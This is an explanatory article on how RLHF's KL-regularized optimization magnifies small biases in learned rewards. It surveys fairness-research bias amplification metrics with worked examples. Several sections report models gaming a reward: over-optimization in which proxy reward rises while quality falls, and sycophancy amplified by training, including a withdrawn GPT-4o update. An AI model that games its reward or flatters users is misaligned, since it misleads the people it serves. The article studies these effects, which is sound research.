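# Measuring How Policy Optimization Magnifies Biases in Learned Rewards

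## How a learned reward shapes a language model, and what it means to magnify a bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the kind of response that people prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a question-answering dataset in which annotators had chosen the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Training increased the average length of the model's answers from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

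Length is the best-known of several biases that training can magnify. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists verbosity, agreement with the user and heavy formatting as biases in preference data that training amplifies in the model's behaviour. Researchers who study the fairness of classifiers call a similar effect bias amplification and have metrics for it. Whether those metrics apply to language models depends on what happens between the annotators' choices and the finished model.

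### Comparisons, reward model, policy

Policy optimization starts from a model that developers have trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on examples of good responses. This model can already hold a conversation and is called the base policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning and, for a language model, means the probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

The first stage is to collect comparisons. Developers typically sample two responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. Comparisons can also come from other sources, and Singhal and colleagues included upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site and pairs in which the losing response came from a model told to be unhelpful. The developers end up with a list of winners and losers, usually with no record of why each winner was chosen. One annotator may have picked an answer because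 it was accurate, another because it looked thorough.

Random disagreement between annotators averages out as more judgments are collected, but a shared leaning remains. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a hypothetical case in which annotators under strain come to prefer more validating responses. If a fifth of the judgments come from such annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more data under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 53% more precise.

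The second stage turns the list into a scoring rule, the reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number per response. To fit it, developers assume that scores and choices obey the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A over B are r(A) − r(B). Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

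Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Conversely, a preference of 53% corresponds to a difference of 0.12, and the 55.7% preference for longer answers corresponds to about 0.23. So a reward model that had learned only how often longer answers win would score the longer answer of each pair about 0.23 higher, which accurately reflects a small preference.

Lambert stresses in *Lecture 2* of the same course that only differences between rewards matter in this formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and anyone who wants to know whether a reward model favours lists has to compare responses with and without lists on the same prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions also explain the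 same comparisons, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can be indistinguishable from one that contributes to it. For example, if the longer answers in a dataset also tend to be more complete, a score that rises with length will predict much the same choices as one that rises with completeness.

In the third stage, developers train the policy against the reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high scorers more probable. Without any restraint this can carry the policy into text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the base policy. They look for the policy π that maximizes

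average reward r(x, y) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from π, and π₀ is the base policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes responses from π, asks how many times more probable each is under π than under π₀, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that the base policy seldom gave. In words: earn as much reward as possible, at a price for every departure from the original model.

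The KL coefficient, 1/η, sets the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and η is the optimization strength. A larger η weakens the penalty. The literature uses β for both quantities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the KL coefficient, whereas *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it for the inverse. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference in the first paper and lets it move further away in the second.

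A value of η is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by that number, as Lamparth and colleagues note. Their main experiment used a coefficient of 0.02, which makes η 50, while Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, which makes it 25. The first team did not necessarily optimize twice as hard, because the two teams used different reward models, and a reward difference of 1 may not mean the same in both.

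Two alternatives are best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO). Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy itself stays unchanged, and a larger N corresponds to a larger η. DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using a loss derived from the penalized objective above. It needs no separate reward model because the shift in each response's probability relative to the base policy serves as an implicit reward.

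### What counts as a bias

"Bias" here means a systematic tendency, not necessarily a bad one. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs may be more informative, and Lambert observes that average users on a public leaderboard prefer longer, complete answers. Some refusals are also desirable, because a model that never refused anything would help with crimes. So if training makes responses longer or refusals more common, that alone does not show that anything went wrong.

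Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true quality of a response does not depend on it once the prompt and the response's other features are known. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can observe true quality directly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a more modest criterion. With correctness held fixed, wordiness alone should not lead a reward model to rank a wrong answer above a right one. The paper does not require "global length neutrality".

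Reward models can also be biased against long answers, although people expect the opposite. Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, an older one favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against wordiness, penalized them, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer ranked above a wordy right one. Policies follow biases in both directions. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training runs that differed in how strongly the researchers had corrected the reward for its dependence on length. With no correction, the reward favoured short responses and responses shrank by 35%, while with the full correction they grew by 34%. Neither change happened because shorter or longer answers were more correct. A measurement that checks only for growth would have missed the first change, and the second shows that training on a "debiased"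 reward can still change a policy's behaviour.

### Inheriting, magnifying and over-optimizing

People who complain that RLHF "amplified" something may have any of three situations in mind, and the evidence needed is different for each.

In an example with invented figures, the base policy uses a bulleted list in 30% of its responses. Annotators compare random pairs of these responses, and when only one of the two contains a list, they choose it 55% of the time. As a result, about 32% of the chosen responses contain a list. A policy trained only to imitate the chosen responses would also use lists about 32% of the time, and could fairly be said to have inherited the annotators' slight preference for lists.

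Now suppose that RLHF produces a policy that uses lists in 60% of its responses. (An η of a little over 6 would be enough if only lists affected the reward.) This policy has magnified the taste by 28 percentage points relative to the chosen responses and by 30 relative to the base policy, so a figure for magnification can't be interpreted without its baseline. Subtracting the annotators' 55% to get 5 points would be a mistake, because the 55% is a share of choices and the 60% is a share of responses.

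A model that only inherits a bias scores zero on this scale. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), a study of image classifiers, states that a score of zero means the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels in the dataset, which may be very biased. A negative score means that the model reduced the bias.

A policy is over-optimized when its reward keeps rising but the quality of its outputs falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with both. The proxy reward kept rising, while the "gold" reward from the large model rose, peaked and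 then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what people wanted.

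*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how far a policy can usefully be optimized to the amount of preference data. In its analysis, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fit this form closely. Under this scaling, the achievable gain stops growing once K reaches about log M, and doubling that limit requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Beyond that limit, more optimization doesn't increase the achievable true reward, but it can still raise the proxy reward by making the policy do more of whatever the reward model slightly favours.

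That is one way in which magnification and over-optimization go together, but each can also occur without the other. On the rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found, responses can grow longer or include more lists while quality is still improving. In the length case, simulated annotators preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, so there is magnification without a demonstrated loss of quality, though such annotators may themselves favor longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues produced the reverse. When they added a penalty on length, responses became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, which tracking length alone would not have revealed.

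### A number, and a stage to trace it to

The fairness metrics compare a trained model's biases with those of its training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, defines bias amplification as the difference between the two, and *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), which proposes one of the main metrics, starts from the same idea. This comparison makes sense for a classifier because its task is to reproduce the labels, so exaggerating a correlation in them is a mistake.

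RLHF is meant to magnify some tendencies in its data rather than reproduce their rates. Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference training with the example of a misconception that half the population believes. Developers want the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. They also want a coding assistant to favor the good code in its training data, even where good code is rare. A metric that counts every excess over the data as a defect will therefore count the successes as defects too, unless its users first decide which tendencies they want and how much of each.

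The excess can also have more than one source. Singhal and colleagues tried remedies at every stage and concluded that reward models were the dominant source of the growth in length. Shapira and colleagues, in a mathematical analysis of models that agree with users' false beliefs, trace the bias to the annotators' preferences and hold that optimization can amplify it but does not create it. These conclusions concern different behaviours and may both be right. But a single number comparing the data with the finished policy would look the same whether the reward model had exaggerated the annotators' bias or had reproduced it exactly and a large η had then amplified it.

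Developers face this problem in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew because the model had become too eager to please. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying the shift". The company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its account does not quantify the amplification. Could a metric based on the logic of the fairness literature measure it, and could developers use the result to decide whether to change the comparisons, the reward model or the optimization strength?

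## The bias amplification metrics of fairness research

Fairness researchers developed their metrics on image classifiers, which name what a photograph shows and are usually clearly right or wrong. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first metric. It used two collections of labelled photographs: imSitu, which records an activity and who performs it, and COCO, which records everyday objects. In 67% of imSitu's training pictures of cooking, the cook was a woman. After training, the model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of the pictures it labelled as cooking.

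### Counting how often two labels meet

The metric starts from a share. For an object o and a group g,

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures that combine the object with the group, and the sum runs over all groups. For keyboards and men in COCO, the share was .70 in the training labels and .83 in the model's predictions, so the amplification for this pair is .13.

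The overall score averages such differences:

(1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], over all pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1/|G|

Here b\* is the share in the training labels, b̃ is the share in the predictions, |O| is the number of objects and |G| is the number of groups. The condition at the end selects the group that an object is already skewed towards. With two groups, that is the group with more than half of the object's pictures.

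For the 66 COCO objects that Zhao and colleagues studied, the score on test pictures was .040, so the gender that already dominated an object's pictures gained four percentage points on average. The gain was larger for objects that leaned more strongly toward one gender. On a separate set of development pictures, it averaged .036 for all objects and .081 for objects whose dominant gender had a training share above .7.

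The same paper offered a remedy that adjusts the predictions for all test pictures together so that each object's gender ratio stays within .05 of its training ratio. This cut the score from .040 to .021 with almost no loss of accuracy. The metric is also easy to compute because it needs no correct labels for the test pictures. It uses only counts of the model's predictions and assumes that training and test pictures come from the same distribution.

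### Three ways for the count to go wrong

Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky raised three objections to this score in *Directional Bias Amplification* and illustrated two of them with small made-up datasets. In the tables below, the model's task is to predict whether a person is painting, and it always recognizes the person's group.

The score counts only positive correlations. Take three groups:

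| Group | People | Painting, true labels | Painting, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Group 1 contains 40 of the 70 painters, or 57%. Groups 2 and 3 contain 14% and 29%, which are below the one-third threshold, so only group 1 counts toward the sum. Group 1 also contains 40 of the 70 predicted painters, so the score is zero, even though the model predicts that nobody in group 2, where painting is rare, is a painter and that everyone in group 3 is.

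Even with only groups 1 and 2, the scale is uneven, because two models can each make ten errors that exaggerate the same correlation and still get different scores. If a model misses the ten painters in group 2, group 1's share of painters rises from 40/50 to 40/40, an amplification of .20. If it instead wrongly labels the ten non-painters in group 1 as painters, the share rises from 40/50 to 50/60, an amplification of only .033.

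The second objection concerns groups of unequal size:

| Group | People | Painting, true labels | Painting, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Thirty of the 50 painters are in group 1, so the formula treats painting as typical of group 1. But only a third of group 1 paints, compared with two thirds of group 2. The model exaggerates this difference as much as possible, yet its score is 0/30 − 30/50 = −.60, which would normally mean that it had reduced the bias. The same problem occurs in real data such as COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men make up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, less than their share of the whole dataset, but the older metric still counts ovens as a male object. When a model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the dataset did, the score for ovens was −.10.

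The last objection is that the score merges two directions of influence. In an invented example, 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are painting.

| | Women among predicted painters | Men among predicted painters | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 60 | 40 | none |
| Model X | 75 | 25 | wrong about who is painting |
| Model Y | 75 | 25 | takes 15 painting men for women |

Both models score .15, but the first needs a better painting detector and the second needs a better gender detector. Wang and Russakovsky traced the problem with keyboards in COCO to the gender predictor. Among pictures of men, the model predicted keyboards less often than they occurred (.0020 versus .0032), but among pictures of keyboards, it predicted men more often than they occurred (.78 versus .70). Improving the keyboard detector would therefore not have helped.

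### The directional formula

Their replacement is

BiasAmp→ = (1 / |A||T|) × Σ [y × Δ − (1 − y) × Δ], over all groups a and tasks t

where |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and tasks. The indicator y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would if they were independent, P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. This amounts to asking whether the group does the task more often than people in general do, so the size of the group no longer matters. One computes y on the training data and everything else on the test data.

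Δ is the change that the model made, and it comes in two versions. A hat marks a prediction:

- attribute to task (A→T): Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a)
- task to attribute (T→A): Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t)

Each version holds the true value of one variable fixed and measures errors in the other, which separates model X from model Y. The minus sign in the sum accounts for negative correlations, so when a group does something less often than average, a further decrease counts as amplification.

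For the first table, the A→T calculation runs as follows. The overall rate of painting is 70/130, or .54.

| Group | True rate | y | Predicted rate | Δ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | 1 | .80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | .20 | 0 | 0 | −.20 | +.20 |
| 3 | .67 | 1 | 1.00 | +.33 | +.33 |

The contributions add up to .533, and dividing by three groups and one task gives a score of .178, compared with zero under the older metric. For the second table, the new score is .333 and the older one is −.60. Model X scores .15 in the A→T direction and zero in the other, and model Y's scores are the reverse.

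A test on real photographs supports the separation. Wang and Russakovsky trained classifiers on COCO pictures in which they masked progressively more of the people. As less of a person is visible, gender should influence the model's object predictions less, and the objects should influence its gender predictions more. As expected, the A→T score fell from .0009 to −.0051 and the T→A score rose from .0267 to .0491. The older score rose from .0101 to .0193, as if hiding people's gender had made the model more biased in general.

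The new scores also have limits. T→A and A→T scores are not comparable with each other, and neither is comparable across datasets. Retraining the same model from a different random start can change the amplification score considerably while barely changing accuracy, so a single run is weak evidence. Of the 48 fairness papers that the two researchers surveyed, 25 had results without error bars. Because contributions can be negative, an average near zero can hide pairs that moved strongly in opposite directions.

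### One threshold

Wang and Russakovsky also reanalysed the original predictions on COCO. A classifier assigns each picture a probability that it shows a man, and a threshold converts that probability into a prediction. The original model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, but men appeared in only 71.2%. Without retraining the model, they adjusted the threshold until it predicted men at the rate found in the dataset. The older score fell from .040 to .001, a larger improvement than the purpose-built remedy had achieved.

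The reason is easy to see in retrospect. Men formed the majority in the pictures of 86.6% of the objects, so a general readiness to answer "man" raised the score for nearly all of them at once. Most of the famous .040 was an excess of one answer and had little to do with particular objects. (The remaining .001 is an average, and individual objects may still have shifted.)

*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) finds something similar in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Changing the sampling method or its settings can raise or lower bias amplification in a trained model. An amplification score therefore describes a model together with a rule for turning its probabilities into outputs, and comparisons between models have to hold that rule fixed.

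### Guessing the attribute

Both scores so far depend on correlations between labels, and they return zero when the training labels are balanced. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women cook in the training pictures, but that children, who are not labelled, appear more often with women. If the model learns to associate children with cooking, it will label women as cooking too often. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives this example and proposes a method, called leakage amplification in later papers, for detecting such effects.

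The method has four steps. The first trains an auxiliary model, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from only the true object labels of a picture. The attacker's accuracy on new pictures is the dataset leakage, which was 67.7% for COCO, where chance is 50%. The second step randomly flips some of the true labels until they are as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. This adjustment is needed for a fair comparison because random errors make gender harder to guess, and it lowers the leakage to 60.5%. The third step trains another attacker on the classifier's outputs, and this attacker's accuracy is 70.5%. The fourth subtracts the adjusted dataset leakage from this accuracy to give the amplification, 9.9 points.

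| Dataset | Labels at matched accuracy (%) | Model outputs (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing the data made the labels nearly uninformative about gender, as intended, but did not change the amplification. None of these classifiers had to predict gender.

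Some of the gap between the dataset and model figures may come from the format of the attacker's inputs. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker yes-or-no labels in the dataset case and the classifier's raw numerical scores in the model case, and raw scores carry more information. Their comparisons between models are less affected, since the attacker gets raw scores from every model.

The earlier work's remedy, which had roughly halved the co-occurrence score, slightly raised leakage amplification, from 12.9 points to 13.2. A training method that penalized the network for encoding gender lowered it to 4.8. Whether the first remedy worked therefore depends on the metric used. It adjusted the ratios among the outputs, probably without changing the visual features behind them.

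Measured leakage depends on the attacker. A better attacker might extract more, so Wang and colleagues treat the measurement as a lower bound. Changing the attacker's size or training data moved model leakage between 68.5% and 71.0%, a range of 2.5 points, while the amplification itself is about 10 points. The result also doesn't show whether gender influences the objects or the objects influence gender.

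Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, tried to keep the attacker and recover the direction. The name stands for Directional Predictability Amplification. For the A→T direction, one attacker guesses the true task labels from the group, and a second guesses the model's task predictions from the group. If Ψ(data) and Ψ(model) measure how well the two attackers do, then

DPA = (Ψ(model) − Ψ(data)) / (Ψ(model) + Ψ(data))

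The T→A version predicts the group from the true task. In both cases, the true labels are first randomly flipped until they are only as accurate as the model. The T→A score rose from .023 to .104 on a balanced subset of COCO as people were progressively masked, while the two co-occurrence scores stayed at zero.

Dividing by the sum keeps the result between −1 and 1 and makes it less sensitive to the choice of attacker. It also builds in the judgment that new bias in neutral data is worse than the same increase in data that was already skewed. A rise from 0 to .05 gives a DPA of 1, while a rise from .90 to .95 gives about .03. Someone who cares about how many people a model affects might want the two rises to count equally.

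### When two metrics disagree about the sign

Tokas and colleagues report a case in which the directional metric and DPA give opposite answers for the same predictions. They trained a decision tree on COMPAS, a set of records of people who had been arrested, to predict a person's race and whether police arrested the person again within two years. The T→A direction concerns the guesses about race:

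| | White, true labels | White, predictions | Black, true labels | Black, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,229 | 1,056 | 1,402 | 1,575 |
| New arrest | 874 | 1,115 | 1,773 | 1,532 |

In the true labels, white people make up 47% of those with no new arrest and 33% of those with one. In the predictions, the shares are 40% and 42%, so the association has reversed slightly. The directional metric is therefore negative, at −.078, while DPA is +.063.

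DPA depends on how easily an attacker can guess race from the arrest outcome, which depends on how unequal the numbers of white and Black people are within each row. The differences are 173 and 899 people in the true labels, and 519 and 417 in the predictions. The total falls from 1,072 to 936, which by itself would still suggest a reduction. But the decision tree was right about race only 69% of the time, so DPA's procedure first flips 31% of the true race labels at random. This shrinks the differences in the labels to about 66 and 342. Their total is now far below the model's 936, so the score turns positive. The two metrics make different but legitimate comparisons. The directional metric compares the model with the data as they are, while DPA compares it with an imaginary model that is equally inaccurate but makes its mistakes at random.

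The metrics also differ in what counts as unbiased data. If 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 men and 25 women succeed, the data is unbiased under the directional metric because both groups have a success rate of 25%, but biased under DPA because the four combinations of gender and outcome have unequal counts. Tokas and colleagues themselves recommend the directional metric for cases like hiring, where one outcome is naturally rarer. DPA also has no scores for single pairs, so if a model exaggerates one stereotype and weakens another, only the net result appears.

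### From labels to sentences

Most of these metrics need a list of categories, but captions are free text. Matching words to categories would not distinguish "He has a ball" from "He does not have a ball", because both contain the same gender and object words. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) extended the attacker approach to captions. They remove the words that reveal gender from each caption, train an attacker to guess the gender from the remaining words, and compare the results for captions written by people and by the captioning model. They first replace human words that the model never uses with the nearest words it does use, because people's larger vocabulary would otherwise distort the comparison.

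One test used human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. For example, men mostly lay on the bed and women mostly sat on it. As the imbalance between the verbs grew from 30:20 to 45:5, the measure of bias in the captions rose from .64 to .89. The two metrics that use only gender and object labels stayed at .50, which indicates no bias.

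Nair and colleagues need the probability of a whole sentence to give the measure a direction, but they use the frequency of its object word instead. They warn that this can give wrong amounts if other words carry bias. Assuming that those words carry none is questionable, because the metric is promoted for detecting bias in them.

Three of the 13 captioning models they tested were not trained on COCO's captions, which serve as the baseline. For those three, they write, the score measures a difference in bias between two sets of captions and should not be called amplification.

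Other recent work adapts the metrics to particular uses. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) takes both the true and the predicted counts from the test set, so that shifts between training and test data do not affect the score, and gives rare combinations extra weight. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies the A→T idea to software that grades students who are still learning English. Its score is the gap between the two groups in predicted high grades minus the gap in true high grades. The paper breaks this score down into kinds of error, which helps developers see which errors to fix. A group's predicted share of high grades equals its true share plus the share of undeserved high grades minus the share of missed ones, so the gap can widen only if the two groups differ in undeserved minus missed high grades.

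### When classifiers amplify

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Melissa Hall and colleagues used controlled experiments to investigate why amplification happens. They took standard datasets of small images, randomly split the classes into "positive" and "negative", and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. Inversion is unrelated to what an image shows, so the researchers could set its correlation with the label exactly. At a medium setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. They measured amplification with the directional A→T metric, usually averaged over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

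The models did not amplify bias when the data had no correlation between inversion and label. They consistently exaggerated a partial correlation, and up to a point, amplification increased with the strength of the correlation. When inversion completely determined the label, no amplification was possible. In that case, the score on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, became negative, probably because the model sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

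Amplification was lowest at intermediate model capacity and rose on either side, whether the researchers varied depth (8 to 110 layers), width or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They suspect that small models rely on inversion because they have the capacity for little else, while large ones use it to become more confident. The weight decay with the least amplification (5.2 × 10⁻⁴) was higher than the one with the best accuracy (1.9 × 10⁻⁴), so tuning for accuracy alone may leave some avoidable amplification. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Amplification was also lower with very small training sets, apparently because the model never learned the correlation.

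The most informative result is that amplification was highest early in training and declined as the models learned to recognize the objects. At first, the models were quickly right about pictures that fit the correlation and mostly wrong about those that went against it. Hall and colleagues suspected that this happened because inversion is easier to recognize than a picture's content. When they swapped the two, making inversion the label and content the group, early training dampened the bias instead of amplifying it.

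In a further experiment, they blended a photograph showing the class with one showing the group and varied the mixture. When the group photograph was faint, the models reduced the bias. As it came to dominate the blend, the bias amplification score rose and became positive. This suggests that classifiers amplify a correlation mainly when the correlated feature is easier to detect than the class itself. The evidence comes from image problems with two classes and two groups, and the paper lists language modeling among the settings still to be studied.

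*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyzes amplification mathematically and defines it differently. It compares the error gap between two groups under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model, and counts bias as amplified when the first gap is larger. The paper derives formulas for these errors in a simplified linear setting, where amplification can occur even when the groups are equal in size and there is no spurious correlation. There may also be a best training time or penalty strength for avoiding it. These results broadly agree with the experiments, but they concern a ratio of error gaps rather than a change in prediction rates, and one can increase without the other.

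Little is known beyond such small settings. *Position* (2026), which calls for studying models during training, still cites the finding about easily recognized groups. It also notes that the field lacks quantitative studies connecting data imbalances with model biases "across the full pipeline".

### A group, a label and a right answer

Every metric described here requires a group label for each example, and these labels are often missing or second-hand. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* notes that image collections rarely include self-reported gender or race, so researchers use annotators' impressions instead. In the experiments with inverted images, the labels were certain because the researchers had created the groups.

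The metrics also need a task label separate from the group, to measure how the two are correlated, and they assume that the correct label is known. Wang and Russakovsky state this assumption and describe two applications where it fails. For predictions of reoffending, they found amplification close to zero at almost every risk threshold, even though false positive rates differed widely between racial groups. In a sentence-completion test, where many words fit the blank, they had to choose the baseline correlations themselves.

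A language model's responses are more like sentence completions than like predictions of whether a photograph contains a keyboard, which can be checked against a correct label. There is no correct label for whether the answer to a question about photosynthesis should contain a bulleted list.

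## Why optimization turns a small reward gap into a large change in behaviour

One can calculate how often to expect a model to use bulleted lists after training from the base policy's rate, the rewards of responses with and without lists, and the optimization strength η. This calculation doesn't require knowing how often the model ought to use lists, which nobody can say.

Suppose the base policy uses a list in 20% of its responses to some prompt, and every response with a list has a reward 0.5 higher than every response without one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators comparing a response with a list to one without would choose the list 62% of the time. Optimizing for this mild preference can still raise the share of responses with a list from 20% to 97%.

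### The best policy under a KL penalty

If a policy could assign any probabilities at all to responses, the best one under the KL penalty for leaving the base policy π₀ would be

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(η r) over the base policy's responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective shows why it is the best choice. For any policy π, reward minus penalty comes to

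(1/η) × [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π\*)]

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* has the highest value.

Optimization therefore reweights the responses that the base policy already gives. In the example, it multiplies the probability of every response with a list, relative to every response without one, by an extra factor of exp(0.5η), and the odds of a list rise from 0.25 by the same factor.

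| η | Factor | Odds of a list | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 3.05 | 75% |
| 10 | 148 | 37.1 | 97% |

The annotators favour lists by odds of 62 to 38, or 1.65 to 1. Optimization at η = 1 multiplies the policy's odds of producing a list by this factor, and at η = 10 by its tenth power. Even if the policy initially produced lists only 1% of the time, η = 10 would raise the rate to 60%. At η = 25, the value that Singhal and colleagues used, a reward gap of 0.1, which corresponds to a preference of 52.5%, would raise the rate from 20% to 75%.

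*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) describes the limiting case, in which nothing restrains the optimization. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy that maximizes reward gives that response every time. This happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so magnification alone is not evidence of a faulty reward model.

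Xiao and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty introduces a bias of its own, because it passes on the base policy's biases. In extreme cases, which they call preference collapse, the trained policy virtually ignores minority preferences. A milder case is a prompt with only two possible responses, where the policy should give each as often as people prefer it. If people prefer one response 62% of the time and the base policy gives the two equally often, η = 1 achieves this. If the base policy gives the preferred response only 20% of the time, η = 1 raises that to only 29%, and reaching 62% requires an η of about 3.8. No single value therefore works for all prompts. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that encourages varied responses, so that the optimal policy matches the preferences. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences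 from 2.23 to 1.57. Matching preferences is a sensible target for questions of taste, but usually not for questions of fact.

### A covariance under the base policy

Real responses do not fall into two groups with constant rewards. Shapira and colleagues give a formula that needs no such assumption. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for any prompt,

new rate − base rate = Cov(g, exp(η r)) / Z

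where the covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, taken over the base policy's responses. The proof is short. The new rate is the average of g × exp(η r) / Z under the base policy. Since Z is itself the average of exp(η r), subtracting the base rate leaves the covariance divided by Z. The identity also holds for behaviours that come in degrees, as long as the measure has an upper and a lower limit.

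Everything on the right-hand side exists before training starts. One can sample responses from the base policy, score them with the reward model, and calculate where the optimum lies. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(η r) among responses with and without the behaviour. In the example at η = 1, setting the lower reward to 0 gives m₁ = 1.65, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.13. The change is 0.16 × 0.65 / 1.13, or 9.2 percentage points, which agrees with the table. (The same two averages determine the smallest penalty on the behaviour that would cancel an increase.)

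Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that a base policy with p close to 0 or 1 hardly changes. This is right when optimization is weak. At η = 1, for example, a rate of 1% rises only to 1.6%. But m₁ can grow large enough to outweigh a small p, and at η = 10 the same 1% rises to 60%.

When η is small, exp(η r) is close to 1 + η r, and the formula simplifies to

change ≈ η × Cov(g, r) = η × p(1 − p) × reward gap

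The reward gap is the mean reward of responses with the behaviour minus the mean reward of those without it. In the example, the approximation gives a change of 8 points at η = 1, where the exact change is 9.2. At η = 5 it gives 40 points instead of 55, and at η = 20 it gives an impossible 160. The approximation is mainly useful for predicting the direction of the change. If the covariance between behaviour and reward, averaged over a set of prompts, is positive, the average rate of the behaviour rises for every η below some threshold, but the theorem does not specify that threshold.

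### Best-of-N goes by rank

Best-of-N sampling also reweights the base policy, and the formula for it describes the procedure exactly, whereas RLHF only approximates π\*. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than y. The chance that N − 1 other draws all score no higher is U(y) to the power N − 1, and Shapira and colleagues show that

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

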